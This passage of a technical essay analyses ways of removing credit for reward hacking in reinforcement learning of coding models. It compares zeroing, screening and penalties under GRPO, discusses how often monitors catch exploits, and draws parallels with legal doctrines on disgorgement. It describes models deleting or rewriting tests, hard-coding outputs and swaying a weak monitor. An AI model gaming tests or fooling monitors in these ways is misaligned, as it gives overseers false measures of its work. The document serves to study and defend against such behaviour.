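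The designers have to estimate what the delicate state would have been. They can simulate a policy they trust, use a rule for how the state usually changes, or freeze the state at its current value. For most repair tasks, freezing is enough and requires only a saved copy of the tests. Farquhar and colleagues point out that some earlier proposals against reward tampering do this by using the current reward function to evaluate future states. Freezing fails when honest work includes changing the tests. If the task is to rename a function, a competent engineer will rename it in the tests too, and a correct program would fail the old tests. The designers then have to estimate how that engineer would have changed the tests, which is much harder to simulate.

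Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that experiments can't generally identify these effects over more than one time-step. A developer can run the agent's action or the default, but the objective depends on a mixture of the two, in which the program develops as it would under the action and the tests stay as they would be under the default. A simulator can produce this mixture, given further assumptions. The example has this problem if the deletion came earlier in the attempt. The agent may have stopped work because every remaining test passed. With the tests intact, it would have seen four failures and might have kept working. Regrading the final program doesn't account for the repairs it might have made.

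Removing an incentive also doesn't prevent accidents, so the delicate state has to be *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to damage it. In a simulated recommendation service where users grow more interested in whatever they see, path-specific training slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy. But preferences still drifted, as they did somewhat even under random recommendations. Farquhar and colleagues think stability may be a reasonable assumption for systems that designers can isolate, such as the code that computes a reward. Test files probably qualify, although an agent could still delete some by accident while tidying a directory.

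The designers must also decide which parts of the state count as delicate, and this is probably the most serious difficulty in applying the method to reward hacking. In Wong and colleagues' environment, the submitted code could redefine the function that ran the tests, so restoring only the test files would have changed nothing. An agent that hard-codes the expected outputs doesn't change the test files either. If only those files were marked as delicate, both exploits would keep their full reward.

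### Dividing credit between steps

The choice between 0.6 and zero would matter less if the repairs and the deletion could receive separate credit. A natural way to try this is *counterfactual credit*, which gives each step credit equal to the amount by which the score would fall without it.

Without the deletion, the score would be 0.6, so the deletion's credit is 0.4. Without the repairs, the six remaining tests would all fail, so the repairs' credit is 1.0. These credits add up to 1.4, more than the total reward of 1.0, because each step increases the other's effect on the score.

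Measuring the change in score as each step happens avoids the double counting, but the credit each step gets then depends on the order of the steps. The repairs took the score from 0 to 0.6, and the deletion took it from 0.6 to 1.0. If the agent had deleted the four tests first, the score would have stayed at 0, since the other six were still failing, and the repairs would then have raised it to 1.0. An exploit that comes early in a trajectory can therefore look harmless. The Shapley value, a standard rule from cooperative game theory, averages over the possible orders and gives the deletion 0.2 and the repairs 0.8.

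All these methods divide up the proxy reward, and 0.4 of that reward shouldn't exist. If the developer instead measures each step against the restored tests, the repairs earn 0.6 and the deletion earns nothing, whichever comes first. The developer can then reinforce the repairs and either withhold credit from the deletion or discourage it.

This separation is clean only because the agent deleted the tests in a separate command. If an agent instead rewrote a module in a way that fixed six faults and also stopped four tests from running, the honest work and the exploit would be in the same step. Reasoning is also hard to handle, because the passage in which the agent decides to delete the tests doesn't change the score by itself, but it is the part a developer would most like to discourage.

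### Dividing credit between agents

The same problem comes up when several agents work on one task. Suppose one agent makes the six repairs and a second deletes the four tests. If both receive the team's score, both earn 1.0. Counterfactual credit gives the second agent 0.4, the net gain from the exploit. This attributes the gain to the right agent but still rewards that agent for it. The second agent's credit falls to zero only if it is calculated on the restored tests.

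A Stanford student project nevertheless found less reward hacking with counterfactual credit, even though the score it divided was easy to fool. In *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, Park trained teams of three Llama-3.1-8B models on programming problems. The agents discussed each problem in a chat that their instructions described as private. A smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, read the chat and the finished code and gave a score between 0 and 1, which was the only reward. It had no access to the unit tests, which Park ran separately to measure the true pass rate.

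Park compared three ways of dividing the monitor's score. Under the joint rule, every agent received all of it. Under the attribution rule, the monitor graded each agent individually. The counterfactual rule, which Park takes from an earlier method called COMA, gave agent $i$

$$r_i = r_w - \tilde{r}_w^{(i)}$$

where $r_w$ is the monitor's score and $\tilde{r}_w^{(i)}$ is its score after agent $i$ has produced a fresh contribution while the others' contributions stay fixed. The table shows the results on 50 problems that the agents had not trained on, averaged over five training runs. The gap is the monitor's score minus the true pass rate, with its standard error.

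| Rule | True pass rate | Monitor's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.16 ± 0.08 |
| Joint | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 ± 0.07 |
| Attribution | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.25 ± 0.02 |
| Counterfactual | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.03 ± 0.05 |

The teams with counterfactual credit solved the most problems, although the monitor scored them lower than the other two kinds of team. Park attributes this result to tying each agent's reward to its real effect on the score. That can't be the full explanation, because an agent that persuades the monitor also has a real effect on the score, and this monitor was easy to persuade. On 40.5 percent of all evaluation tasks, the program failed but the monitor still gave it at least 0.5. In one case, the monitor praised a team's discussion and peer review even though the code had failed every test.

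Park's formula compares a contribution with a fresh one from the same agent, so an exploit isn't necessarily compared with honest work. If the second agent in the example deletes the tests on every attempt, its fresh contribution deletes them too, and its credit is zero. If it deletes them half the time, each deletion gets an average credit of 0.2 and each honest contribution gets −0.2. In theory, the rule therefore rewards the exploit until the agent uses it every time.

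The counterfactual teams may simply have had less incentive to please the monitor, since differences between scores tend to be smaller than the scores themselves. But they did learn from training, as their true pass rate on the training problems rose by 0.13, almost as much as the 0.15 under the joint rule. The project used one pair of models and one type of task, so its results justify testing counterfactual credit more widely but not yet relying on it. Counterfactual credit also requires one extra monitor evaluation per agent for each attempt.

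### Net profit and gross receipts in court

Judges have long disagreed about whether to measure a wrongful gain gross or net. In *Liu v. SEC* (2020), the US Supreme Court considered disgorgement orders won by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets. The Court held 8–1 that such awards are allowed if they don't exceed the wrongdoer's net profits and they go to victims, according to SCOTUSblog's *Liu v. Securities and Exchange Commission*.

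Courts must therefore deduct legitimate expenses. The defendants in *Liu* had spent some of the money on leases and cancer-treatment equipment. Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Upholds SEC's Ability to Seek Disgorgement, With Limits* notes that this spending arguably had value apart from the fraud, and that the Supreme Court left the lower court to decide whether to deduct it. But a defendant may lose the deductions if the "entire profit" of a business results from the wrong, according to McDermott's *Supreme Court Limits Disgorgement in SEC Enforcement Actions*.

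The six repairs resemble the medical equipment, because they would be worth having even if the agent had never touched the tests. The OpenAI agent that copied a hidden library into its submission resembles the exception. Without the copied code there would have been little or nothing to grade, so the gross and net gains are practically the same. The subtraction is slightly different in training, because a developer deducts what the honest work earned, whereas a court deducts what the defendant spent.

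A closer parallel is a 1936 Kentucky case cited in the US Supreme Court's *Sripetch v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026). A man had opened a cave to tourists, and about a third of it lay under his neighbour's land. The Kentucky court made him hand over a third of his profits. With four of ten tests deleted, the same arithmetic would take away 0.4 of the reward.

In *Sripetch*, the SEC wanted more than $4.1 million from Ongkaruck Sripetch for frauds involving at least 20 penny-stock companies, and he objected that it hadn't shown that investors lost money. The justices unanimously rejected the objection, because disgorgement depends on the wrongdoer's gain. One of their examples is a company that had to give up the profits it made by using someone else's egg-washing machine without permission, even though the owner had no use for the machine at the time. Likewise, a developer doesn't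 need to show that the deleted tests would have caught a bug that mattered to a user, because the agent didn't earn the 0.4 either way.

The word "proceeds" caused a similar dispute in criminal law. The US Supreme Court's *United States v. Santos* (2008) concerned an illegal lottery in Indiana. Efrain Santos had used its takings to pay his staff and the winners, and prosecutors treated those payments as money laundering because they were transactions in the "proceeds" of crime. He received 60 months in prison for the gambling and 210 months for the laundering. The statute didn't then define "proceeds", which could mean either receipts or profits. Justice Scalia, writing for four of the nine justices, chose profits, because courts resolve an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour.

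Scalia's reason for leniency doesn't apply to training, because the developer writes the rule and can clarify it at any time, and the policy has no right to the benefit of the doubt. His argument about double punishment is more useful. If "proceeds" meant receipts, nearly every illegal lottery would also be money laundering, since nearly every lottery pays its winners. The operator would then face a second, much heavier sentence for conduct that was already part of the first offence. A developer who sets a trajectory's reward to zero for deleting tests and then deducts further points for each missing file may likewise be punishing one act twice.

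Justice Stevens supplied the fifth vote on narrower grounds. He thought "proceeds" could mean profits for a gambling business but gross revenue for contraband sales, because the legislative history supported the wider meaning for contraband. Scalia objected to giving one word two meanings. In training, though, it makes sense for the amount of reward taken away to depend on the exploit. A model that repairs code but deletes some of the tests has still done some honest work that deserves credit, while a model that submits stolen answers has not.

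The UK Supreme Court's *R v Waya* (2012) shows how much the amount taken away can depend on the method of division. Waya lied about his employment and earnings to get a £465,000 mortgage on a £775,000 London flat, and paid the other £310,000 from his own money. By the time of the confiscation hearing, the flat was worth £1.85 million. The trial judge subtracted Waya's £310,000 from that value and ordered him to pay £1.54 million. The Court of Appeal reduced this to £1.11 million, or 60 percent of the flat's value, because the loan had covered 60 percent of the price. The Supreme Court majority reduced it again, to £392,400, according to the UK Human Rights Blog (2012). The lender had been fully secured throughout and had been repaid, so the majority counted only the increase in value attributable to the loan.

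The majority did not adopt a general rule of net profit. It said that offenders can't deduct the cost of committing a crime, such as a bribe to an official. It also said that a court may order one offender to pay all of a sum that several obtained together, partly because courts can seldom work out how criminals divided the money. Developers have less justification for holding one agent responsible for a whole team's gain, since they have the full transcript and can rerun any agent's part.

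But the majority also held that a confiscation order must be proportionate to its purpose, which is to remove the proceeds of crime. It discussed an earlier case, *R v Shabir*, in which prosecutors asked for more than £400,000 from a defendant who had wrongly obtained £464, because he had obtained it together with much larger sums that were rightfully his. The majority considered such an order wholly disproportionate. Zeroing the example trajectory's reward is open to a milder form of this criticism, although no one's property is at stake, because it removes the 0.6 for honest repairs along with the 0.4 for the exploit.

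The majority wrote that if an offender deserves a further financial penalty, a court should impose it openly as a fine. Developers could similarly record the corrected score of 0.6 and any further deduction as separate numbers. Anyone who later reuses the trajectory could then tell how good the program was and how strongly the developer wanted to discourage the deletion.

### What the agent would have earned anyway

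A score of 0.6 credits the agent only for the repairs it made. Had the four failing tests stayed in place, the agent might have repaired two more faults and scored 0.8. By that reasoning, the exploit added only 0.2, and a developer who cancels 0.4 takes away too much.

The defendants made a comparable argument in the UK Supreme Court case *Rukhadze and others v Recovery Partners GP Ltd and another* (2025). They were fiduciaries, meaning that they owed a legal duty of loyalty, in this case to the companies they worked for. They took a business opportunity from those companies and profited from it themselves. English law makes fiduciaries hand over such profits even if they could have made them without breaching their duty. The defendants asked the court to change that rule, and all seven judges refused.

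Lord Briggs, who wrote the leading judgment, explained that the rule deters disloyalty because the duty to hand over the profits is inevitable, and that a defence based on what might have happened would weaken this deterrent. Lord Leggatt disagreed in part. He thought some test of causation was unavoidable, but that the defendants failed it because they would have made none of these profits without the breach. Lord Burrows accepted a causal link between wrong and profit but would not consider what the defendants might have earned lawfully instead. The result in *Waya* was similar. The lender might well have given Waya a mortgage on worse terms if he had told the truth, but the court still took a share of the rise in the flat's value, not just the interest he had saved.

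This also seems right for training, though for a different reason. The update reinforces what the agent wrote, so a reward of 0.8 would reinforce the deletion by giving credit for two repairs that don't exist.

English courts soften the rule with an *equitable allowance*, a deduction for the work and skill that went into the profit. The defendants in *Rukhadze* received an allowance of 25 percent, according to Blackstone Chambers (2025), and had to hand over $134 million, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). A developer could similarly credit a tainted trajectory with a quarter of its honest score. The repairs in the example would then earn 0.15, while an attempt that only deleted tests would still score zero.

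With a reward of 0.15, the deleting attempt has an advantage of −0.34 when the honest attempts score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and −0.04 when they all score 0.2. In both cases the update discourages the deletion. But if every honest attempt scores zero, even 0.15 makes the deleting attempt the best in its group, so the update reinforces the deletion.

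## Removing the credit inside a reinforcement learning update

A developer who has decided that an exploit deserves no credit still has to apply that decision to the update. There are three simple ways to do it. *Zeroing* gives the exploit the reward of a failed attempt. *Screening* leaves the exploit out of the update, so that training neither strengthens nor weakens it. A *punitive penalty* scores the exploit below an honest failure. (Another option, gradient routing, lets the exploit train the model but confines the effect to parameters that the developer can later remove.)

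GRPO compares each attempt with the rest of its group, so all three remedies also change how the honest attempts update the policy. The table applies them to the group of eight attempts, assuming the developer knows exactly which three are exploits.

| Attempts | No remedy | Zeroing | Screening | Penalty (score of −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 honest passes | +0.77 | +1.73 | +1.22 | +1.44 |
| 3 exploits | +0.77 | −0.58 | No update | −1.12 |
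| 3 honest failures | −1.29 | −0.58 | −0.82 | +0.16 |

After zeroing, the group has two rewards of 1 and six of 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The advantage of an honest pass more than doubles because passing is now rarer. The penalty for an honest failure falls by more than half because the exploits no longer raise the mean. The exploits get the same advantage as the honest failures, so the update treats a program that cheated the same as one with a bug.

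Zeroing discourages an exploit only if some other attempt in the group earned a reward. If seven attempts exploit the grader and the eighth fails honestly, all eight rewards are zero and the policy learns nothing from them. A score of −1 for each exploit would give the honest failure an advantage of +2.65 and each exploit −0.38. But even a penalty has no effect if all eight attempts are exploits, because their scores are equal. Only the separate term that keeps the policy close to the reference model can then change the policy.

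One of Wong and colleagues' remedies, which they call a penalty, subtracts 3.0 points. For a successful exploit, this only cancels the reward for passing the tests. An exploit that compiles and passes drops from 3.5 points to 0.5, the same score as an honest failure that compiles. The deduction is a punishment only for attempts that never earned the 3.0 points. For example, an honest failure that compiles but that the monitor flags by mistake ends up with −2.5.

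### Scoring an exploit below an honest failure

With a punitive score of −1, the group's mean falls to −0.125. An honest failure is now slightly above average, so the update makes it more likely, including its bugs. The effect is small here, but it grows with the penalty. If each exploit scores −9, an honest pass gets an advantage of +0.90 and an honest failure +0.68. The difference between them is 0.22, compared with 2.31 under zeroing. The policy then learns mostly not to cheat and little about how to solve the task.

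Jiang and colleagues tested several penalty strengths. They trained Qwen3-8B with the reward

$$R - \lambda\psi$$

where $R$ is 1 if the program passes the visible tests and 0 otherwise, $\psi$ is a monitor's suspicion score between 0 and 1, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the monitor is certain about a successful exploit, $\lambda = 1$ amounts to zeroing, $\lambda = 2$ gives the exploit a score of −1, and $\lambda = 10$ gives it −9.

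Each run lasted 120 steps, with eight attempts at one problem per step. Every 20 steps, the policy attempted 60 problems outside its training set, and GPT-5.4 judged whether the programs that passed had cheated. Some runs trained on 200 problems with correct tests. Others trained on a mixed set that added versions of the same problems whose visible tests contained a wrong expected value, so only a shortcut could pass. The table shows averages over the checkpoints from steps 20 to 120, using the same monitor throughout.

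| Training problems | $\lambda$ | Score of a fully flagged exploit | Cheating, % of passes | Honest passes, % of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 0 | 1 | 81.6 | 8.2 |
| Mixed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 81.3 | 9.5 |
| Mixed | 1 | 0 | 29.8 | 23.1 |
| Mixed | 10 | −9 | 2.7 | 27.4 |
| Correct tests | 0 | 1 | 85.1 | 8.3 |
| Correct tests | 2 | −1 | 2.4 | 28.7 |
| Correct tests | 10 | −9 | 4.7 | 28.7 |

Halving the exploit's reward made almost no difference to cheating. This fits the arithmetic, since an exploit worth 0.5 in the group of eight would still have an advantage of +0.16.

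The partial result at $\lambda = 1$ probably has to do with how GRPO scales rewards. A monitor seldom gives an exploit the maximum suspicion score. If the score is 0.9, the exploit keeps a reward of 0.1. When the other seven attempts are honest failures with zero reward, dividing by the standard deviation turns that 0.1 into an advantage of +2.65, the same as an uncorrected reward of 1 would produce. Such groups should be common, because the mixed set has many problems on which no honest attempt can pass. A developer could avoid this by setting the reward to zero whenever the suspicion score crosses a threshold, instead of subtracting the score.

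The penalty at $\lambda = 1$ did work, but slowly. By step 120, cheating had fallen to 7.0 percent of passes. Jiang and colleagues continued six of these runs, and between steps 260 and 360 they found no cheating, while 21.3 percent of attempts passed honestly.

Across all settings with $\lambda$ at 2 or 10, cheating fell from 82–91 to 1–5 percent of passes. Honest passes rose from 5–8 to 27–32 percent of attempts, and honest programs that also passed the hidden tests rose from 3–6 to about 16–19 percent. In a larger model, Qwen3-14B, cheating also fell, from 95.9 to 4.0 percent of passes. In all these runs, however, the prompt expressly allowed the policy to print the expected outputs. The penalty overrode this permission, but a policy that finds an exploit without being told about it might respond to the penalty differently.

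The strongest penalty also led some policies to stop submitting programs, which the table doesn't show. In ten runs with $\lambda = 10$ and correct tests, an average of 26 percent of attempts at step 120 contained no program, compared with none in the runs without a penalty. The runs varied widely. In one, every attempt was empty at step 120, but most contained a program again by step 240. In another, 98 percent of attempts were still empty at step 360.

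The problem was much worse with another monitor, which read the model's internal activations when the model was asked whether it had responded truthfully. The share of empty attempts rose to 90 percent by step 360. Late in the first 120 steps, this monitor was already deducting an average of 1.99 points from honest programs that passed. A pass earned only 1 point, so an honest pass could score lower than submitting nothing. The problem did not recur after Jiang and colleagues retrained the same kind of monitor on more complete labels, so they can't attribute it to the size of the penalty alone.

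Wong and colleagues saw something similar when they made the deduction proportional to the monitor's score, up to a maximum of twice the reward for passing. In 40 percent of those runs, the policy ended up giving only incorrect answers. Answers in runs that collapsed this way included programs that just printed "Hello, world!".

### Penalties that depend on other attempts

A developer can also make the deduction depend on how suspicious an attempt looks compared with the others in its group. Wu and Tang (2026) do this in *From Rebound to Remedy* with a method called Advantage Modification. They gave two small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, write access to the function that tested the models' programs.

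To measure suspicion, Wu and Tang wrote pairs of sentences, none about programming, that differed only in whether they described taking a shortcut. They averaged the difference in a model's activations across the pairs to get a "shortcut direction", then scored each attempt by how far its activations pointed that way. This score separated exploits from other attempts well, with a value of 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Similar directions for verbosity, formality and code style had values between 0.51 and 0.57.

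The method converts each attempt's score into $z_i$, the number of standard deviations above the group's mean. Attempts at or below the mean keep their reward. One version multiplies the reward of every other attempt by a factor:

$$r'_i = r_i\,(1 - \alpha\,\text{sigmoid}(z_i)) \quad \text{if } z_i > 0$$

The sigmoid function converts any positive $z_i$ into a number between 0.5 and 1. Wu and Tang describe the method as discounting the advantage, but they set $\alpha$ to 2, so the factor lies between 0 and −1, and a successful exploit with an above-average score loses at least its whole reward. In the group of eight, if the three exploits share one high score and the honest attempts share one low score, $z_i$ is 1.29 for each exploit and its reward changes from 1 to −0.57. The honest failures then have an advantage of −0.06, so the update hardly changes their probability.

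Wu and Tang apply the factor before GRPO computes the group's mean and standard deviation, so the reduced rewards also affect the advantages of honest attempts. They report that this suppresses exploits more robustly than removing the shortcut direction from the model's activations during generation.

A relative score nearly always puts some attempts above average, even in a group with no exploits. With $\alpha$ at 2, an honest pass whose score is barely above the mean loses its entire reward. A second version avoids this by subtracting $\alpha z_i$ from the reward, so a slightly high score lowers the reward only slightly. But the effect of subtraction depends on the scale of the rewards. In Wu and Tang's experiments, a pass was worth 3.5 points and an honest failure that compiled was worth 0.5. If the method subtracts the penalty once per attempt, an exploit with a $z_i$ of 1.29 keeps 0.92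 points and still ranks above the honest failure.

Their experiments also suggest that a remedy should protect the credit for honest work. Without a remedy, both models began by rewriting the tests, but their own programs failed the new checks. The models went back to solving problems honestly for about 15 steps, had little success, and returned to rewriting the tests, this time with print statements that could not fail. Wu and Tang then limited how many correct attempts could contribute to each update. As they lowered the limit from 50 to 10, the models returned to cheating sooner.

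Wong and colleagues found the same relationship in runs without a monitor. All of those on hard problems ended in reward hacking, compared with only 60 percent of those on an easier set. Zeroing and penalties both work by comparing an attempt with others, and honest passes are the most useful comparisons.

### Removing profit and punishing conduct

Disgorgement is limited to the profit from a wrong, while the size of a punishment depends mainly on how serious the conduct was. Zeroing is the counterpart of disgorgement, but it can also deter the exploit as a punishment would, depending on how well the other attempts did. This is because GRPO measures a reward against what the other attempts earned, whereas a court measures a defendant's profit against what the defendant had before. In the group of eight, an exploit with a reward of zero has an advantage of −0.58, so the update makes it less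 likely. In a group where no attempt passes honestly, a reward of zero has no effect.

Disgorgement, which makes wrongdoers give up their gains, is a weak deterrent on its own if courts miss some wrongs, because a wrongdoer who is caught only returns to where they started. Training has the same problem: if a monitor misses a few exploits, setting the reward for the rest to zero still leaves exploits with a higher average reward than honest failures. This is the best reason to penalize detected exploits despite the side effects of a penalty.

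A penalty in training is still not much like condemnation. The algorithm receives only a number, so it treats an exploit that scored −1 exactly as it would treat a harmless formatting error with the same score. The policy can learn what the penalty was for only from the contrast with attempts that avoided it. Fining a thief also doesn't improve the position of a bystander who earned nothing, but penalizing an exploit in GRPO raises the advantage of honest failures in the same group, because it lowers the average reward they are compared with.

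The formula that Jiang and colleagues use also differs from punishment in that it discourages successful exploits less than failed ones. With $\lambda = 2$ and a monitor that is certain, a successful exploit scores −1 and a failed one scores −2, because only the successful one gets the point for passing. A developer who wants to discourage exploits equally, whether or not they succeed, could follow the English rule for attempts and give every detected exploit the same low score instead of subtracting from its reward.

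### What screening optimizes

Screening seems the most cautious of the three remedies. It doesn't require deciding how bad an exploit is, and honest attempts get the same advantages they would have had if the exploits had never happened. But it changes the policy's objective from the average reward to the average reward *among attempts the monitor doesn't flag*.

Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, prove this for a different kind of filtering, in which developers discard responses that the system cut off at a length limit. The same derivation applies to exploits. For a given task, let $U$ be the set of unflagged attempts, $\pi(\tau)$ the probability that the policy produces attempt $\tau$, and $R(\tau)$ its reward. The average reward among unflagged attempts is

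$$E[R \mid U] = \frac{\sum_{\tau \in U} \pi(\tau) R(\tau)}{\sum_{\tau \in U} \pi(\tau)}$$

1. The parameters of the policy affect both the top and the bottom of this fraction, so finding the direction that increases it requires the quotient rule.
2. The rule produces one term for the change in the top and subtracts another for the change in the bottom. The second term is multiplied by the fraction itself, $E[R \mid U]$.
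3. The change in a probability equals the probability times the change in its logarithm. Substituting this into both terms and combining them gives

$$\nabla E[R \mid U] = E\big[(R - E[R \mid U])\,\nabla \log \pi(\tau) \mid U\big]$$

The right-hand side describes screening, which takes only the unflagged attempts, subtracts their average reward from each one's reward, and makes those with a positive result more likely. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which changes the size of the step for that task but not its direction.

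This objective doesn't depend on how many attempts are exploits. In the group of eight, two of the five unflagged attempts pass, so the average is 0.4. A policy that exploits the grader on 90 percent of its attempts, passes honestly on 4 percent and fails honestly on 6 percent also has an average of 0.4, so the two are equally good under screening. Zeroing instead maximizes the share of all attempts that pass honestly, which is 25 percent for the group and 4 percent for the policy.

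Under screening, exploits can become more common even if the update never reinforces them. Suppose, as a simplified example, that on a hard task a policy passes honestly 2 percent of the time, fails honestly 60 percent of the time and uses an exploit 38 percent of the time. It has one adjustable score for each outcome, and the softmax function turns the three scores into probabilities. Screening raises the score for passing, lowers the score for failing by the same amount, and leaves the score for exploiting unchanged.

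When honest passes become as common as failures, each accounts for about 18 percent of attempts, and exploits have risen to 63 percent. Failures were so common at the start that reducing them freed more probability than passes gained, and the rest went to exploits. With more training, passes would overtake failures and exploits would become less common again. In a real network, all three outcomes depend on shared parameters, so exploits could also become more or less common for other reasons.

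Zhou and colleagues' experiment shows that the problem with the objective can matter in practice. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm in which a second network, the *critic*, predicts the reward. PPO uses this prediction as the baseline, where GRPO uses the group's mean. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on 200 programming problems with a limit of 32,768 tokens per response, and compared three ways of handling responses that reached the limit.

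Removing these responses from the training of both the policy and the critic improved the average reward of the completed responses, but the share of responses that hit the limit approached 100 percent and the overall reward stayed low. Without any filtering, the reward collapsed repeatedly. Removing the responses from the policy's update but keeping them in the critic's training worked best of the three, although the reward still dropped suddenly near step 160.

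The experiment shows a policy getting better at the responses the filter kept while producing them less and less often. It doesn't show how often screening would let exploits take over, because an overlong response isn't an exploit, and because the critic in the experiment made a prediction at every token, whereas the proof treats each response as a single action.

### Keeping flagged attempts in the baseline

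GRPO has no critic, but a developer can make a similar change by screening exploits from the update while still counting them as zeros in the group's mean and standard deviation. Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, use this rule in a method called ProFIL:

$$A_i = k_i\,\frac{k_i r_i - \text{mean}(k r)}{\text{std}(k r)}$$

Here $k_i$ is 0 if the monitor flags attempt $i$ and 1 if it doesn't. The method also adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. In the group of eight, the honest passes get +1.73 and the honest failures get −0.58, the same as with zeroing, but the exploits get no update.

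This change to ordinary screening restores some of the pressure against exploits. Under screening, the advantages of the five honest attempts add up to zero, so the update moves probability from honest failures to honest passes. Under ProFIL's rule they add up to +1.73, so the update also makes honest attempts as a whole more likely and everything else the policy might do less likely. The pressure is indirect, and it disappears if no honest attempt passes, because every reward in the calculation is then zero.

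Parekh and Goyal developed the method for a different problem, in which a model keeps writing reasoning after it has settled on an answer. Their monitor reads the activations of a frozen copy of the original model. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the share of responses with this padding fell from 26.7 to 7.6 percent. Penalizing length instead made the responses shorter but raised the share with padding to 37.4 percent.

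The effect on accuracy was less clear. ProFIL peaked at 37 percent during training and the ordinary policy at 30 percent, but at the final checkpoint ProFIL solved 18.3 percent of the test problems and the ordinary policy solved 21.4 percent. Parekh and Goyal didn't compare their rule with ordinary screening or test it on reward hacking, so the case for using it against exploits still rests mainly on the arithmetic.

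### Why perfect screening can fail

The most direct comparison of zeroing and screening comes from experiments in December 2025, early in the research that led to Wong and colleagues' environments. Each run trained Qwen3-4B for 200 steps on 992 medium and hard programming problems, with 16 attempts per problem in each group, and each remedy had three runs. As in the later study, a program could redefine the function that tested it.

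Before training, the model exploited this loophole or tried to in 0.09 percent of its responses. After training without a remedy, 79 percent of its responses were exploits, and another 14 percent redefined the test function but also solved the problem. With perfect labels, zeroing, the deduction equal to the task reward, reduced exploits to about 0 percent. Screening reduced them to 0.9 percent. In both cases, the model solved slightly more problems than one trained without the loophole. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* is a conference version of this work that adds a second environment for medical conversations. It likewise reports that the best remedies matched the performance of training without a loophole and caused no significant increase in reward hacking.

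The small difference between 0 and 0.9 percent turned out to be an early sign of a larger problem. In their November 2026 study, Wong and colleagues repeated screening with perfect labels in ten runs of 400 steps, and in four of them exploits came to outnumber correct answers. The earlier result is consistent with this, because if 40 percent of runs fail, three runs in a row will still succeed about one time in five. The earlier runs were also half as long.

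The labels in the failed runs were accurate, and screening removed every trajectory labeled as an exploit. But Wong and colleagues counted an attempt as an exploit only if it replaced the tests *and* its program failed the real ones. An attempt that replaced the tests and also solved the problem therefore stayed in the update with its full reward. An attempt that replaced the tests but failed even its own version also stayed in, though without the reward for passing. In an example run that Wong and colleagues examined, these two kinds of attempt came to make up most of the responses left after screening.

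If one of the two honest passes in the group of eight had also replaced the tests, both would have an advantage of +1.22 after screening, and the update would reinforce the replacement along with the solution. The policy would then be more likely to replace the tests on problems it can't solve, where doing so is an exploit. Screening would remove those exploits from the update without discouraging them, so nothing would counteract the habit as it grew. Zeroing would also reinforce the habit when the program was correct, but it would discourage it when the program was wrong and another attempt in the group had passed.

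The conduct test would have flagged every attempt that replaced the tests. Wong and colleagues reached a similar practical conclusion when they used screening in their other environments. They lowered the monitor's threshold so that it would also catch many of the attempts that didn't count as full exploits, though this meant discarding more honest work.

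## When the monitor misses exploits or flags honest work

Screening failed in four of ten runs even with perfect labels. In ordinary training, the labels come from a monitor, which misses some exploits and flags some honest attempts.

Suppose the monitor catches a share $q$ of all exploits. An exploit that it misses keeps the full reward, $R$. An exploit that it catches loses the reward and also pays an extra penalty, $F$, so it scores $-F$. The average exploit then earns

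$$(1-q)R - qF$$

Let $h$ be the average reward of an honest attempt, failures included. Honest work pays better if $h$ is larger than the expression above, which means

$$F > \frac{(1-q)R - h}{q}$$

If the monitor catches half of the exploits ($q = 0.5$), a pass is worth 1 ($R = 1$) and honest attempts succeed a fifth of the time ($h = 0.2$), then with zeroing alone an exploit still gets 0.5 on average, compared with 0.2 for an honest attempt. The extra penalty has to exceed 0.6 before honest attempts have the higher average reward. Zeroing alone would be enough only if the monitor caught more than 80 percent of exploits.

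In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used GPT-4o to monitor a more capable OpenAI model during training on coding tasks. GPT-4o caught 95 percent of instances of two widespread exploits when it could read the model's reasoning, and 60 percent when it saw only actions and outputs. With the same $R$ and $h$, the 95 percent rate requires no extra penalty, while the 60 percent rate requires one above 0.33.

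Yan and Hewitt (2026) found a much lower rate in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. They trained three models on three tasks whose rewards contradicted the instructions, and a monitor flagged only 18 percent of the exploiting attempts on average. At that rate, $F$ has to exceed 3.4. However, their monitor saw the request and the reasoning but not the output. In one of the tasks, the exploit was to exceed a word limit, which a word count would always catch.

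### The one-over-q rule

A caught exploit loses $R$ and pays $F$, so the total sanction is $R + F$. Written that way, the condition becomes

$$R + F > \frac{R - h}{q}$$

The sanction has to exceed $(R - h)/q$, where $R$ is what cheating earns, $h$ is what honest work earns, and $q$ is the chance of getting caught. On an impossible task, $h$ is zero, so the threshold is $R/q$.

Economists who study law enforcement use nearly the same rule. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974; first published 1968) assumes that people commit an offence if its expected utility exceeds what they could get by spending their time another way. If the authorities catch one offender in four, the fine should then be four times what it would be if they caught everyone.

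The economists' rule usually starts from the harm an offence causes, whereas the training rule starts from the offender's gain. In the basic model in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005), the best fine equals the harm. Someone who gains more than the fine commits the act and pays, which counts as a good outcome because the gain is part of social welfare. Polinsky and Shavell add that leaving such gains out of the calculation would justify stronger, possibly complete, deterrence. The same reasoning applies to the developer, because a reward obtained through an exploit has no value to anyone.

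An extra penalty is unnecessary if the monitor catches every exploit. In *Punitive Damages*, Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue that, for deterrence, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages only if the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. Likewise, if a file comparison catches every edit to the tests, a developer only needs to set the reward for those attempts to zero, provided that honest attempts sometimes succeed.

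Becker's model also implies that if offenders care only about the expected punishment, the state can save money by catching very few of them and punishing those severely. Monitoring takes computation, so a developer might similarly check one attempt in a hundred and set $F$ to 80, which satisfies the formula. Polinsky and Shavell note that in law, a fine can't exceed what the offender owns. The points deducted from a policy have no such cap, but GRPO has a different limit.

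### Where a policy differs from a rational offender

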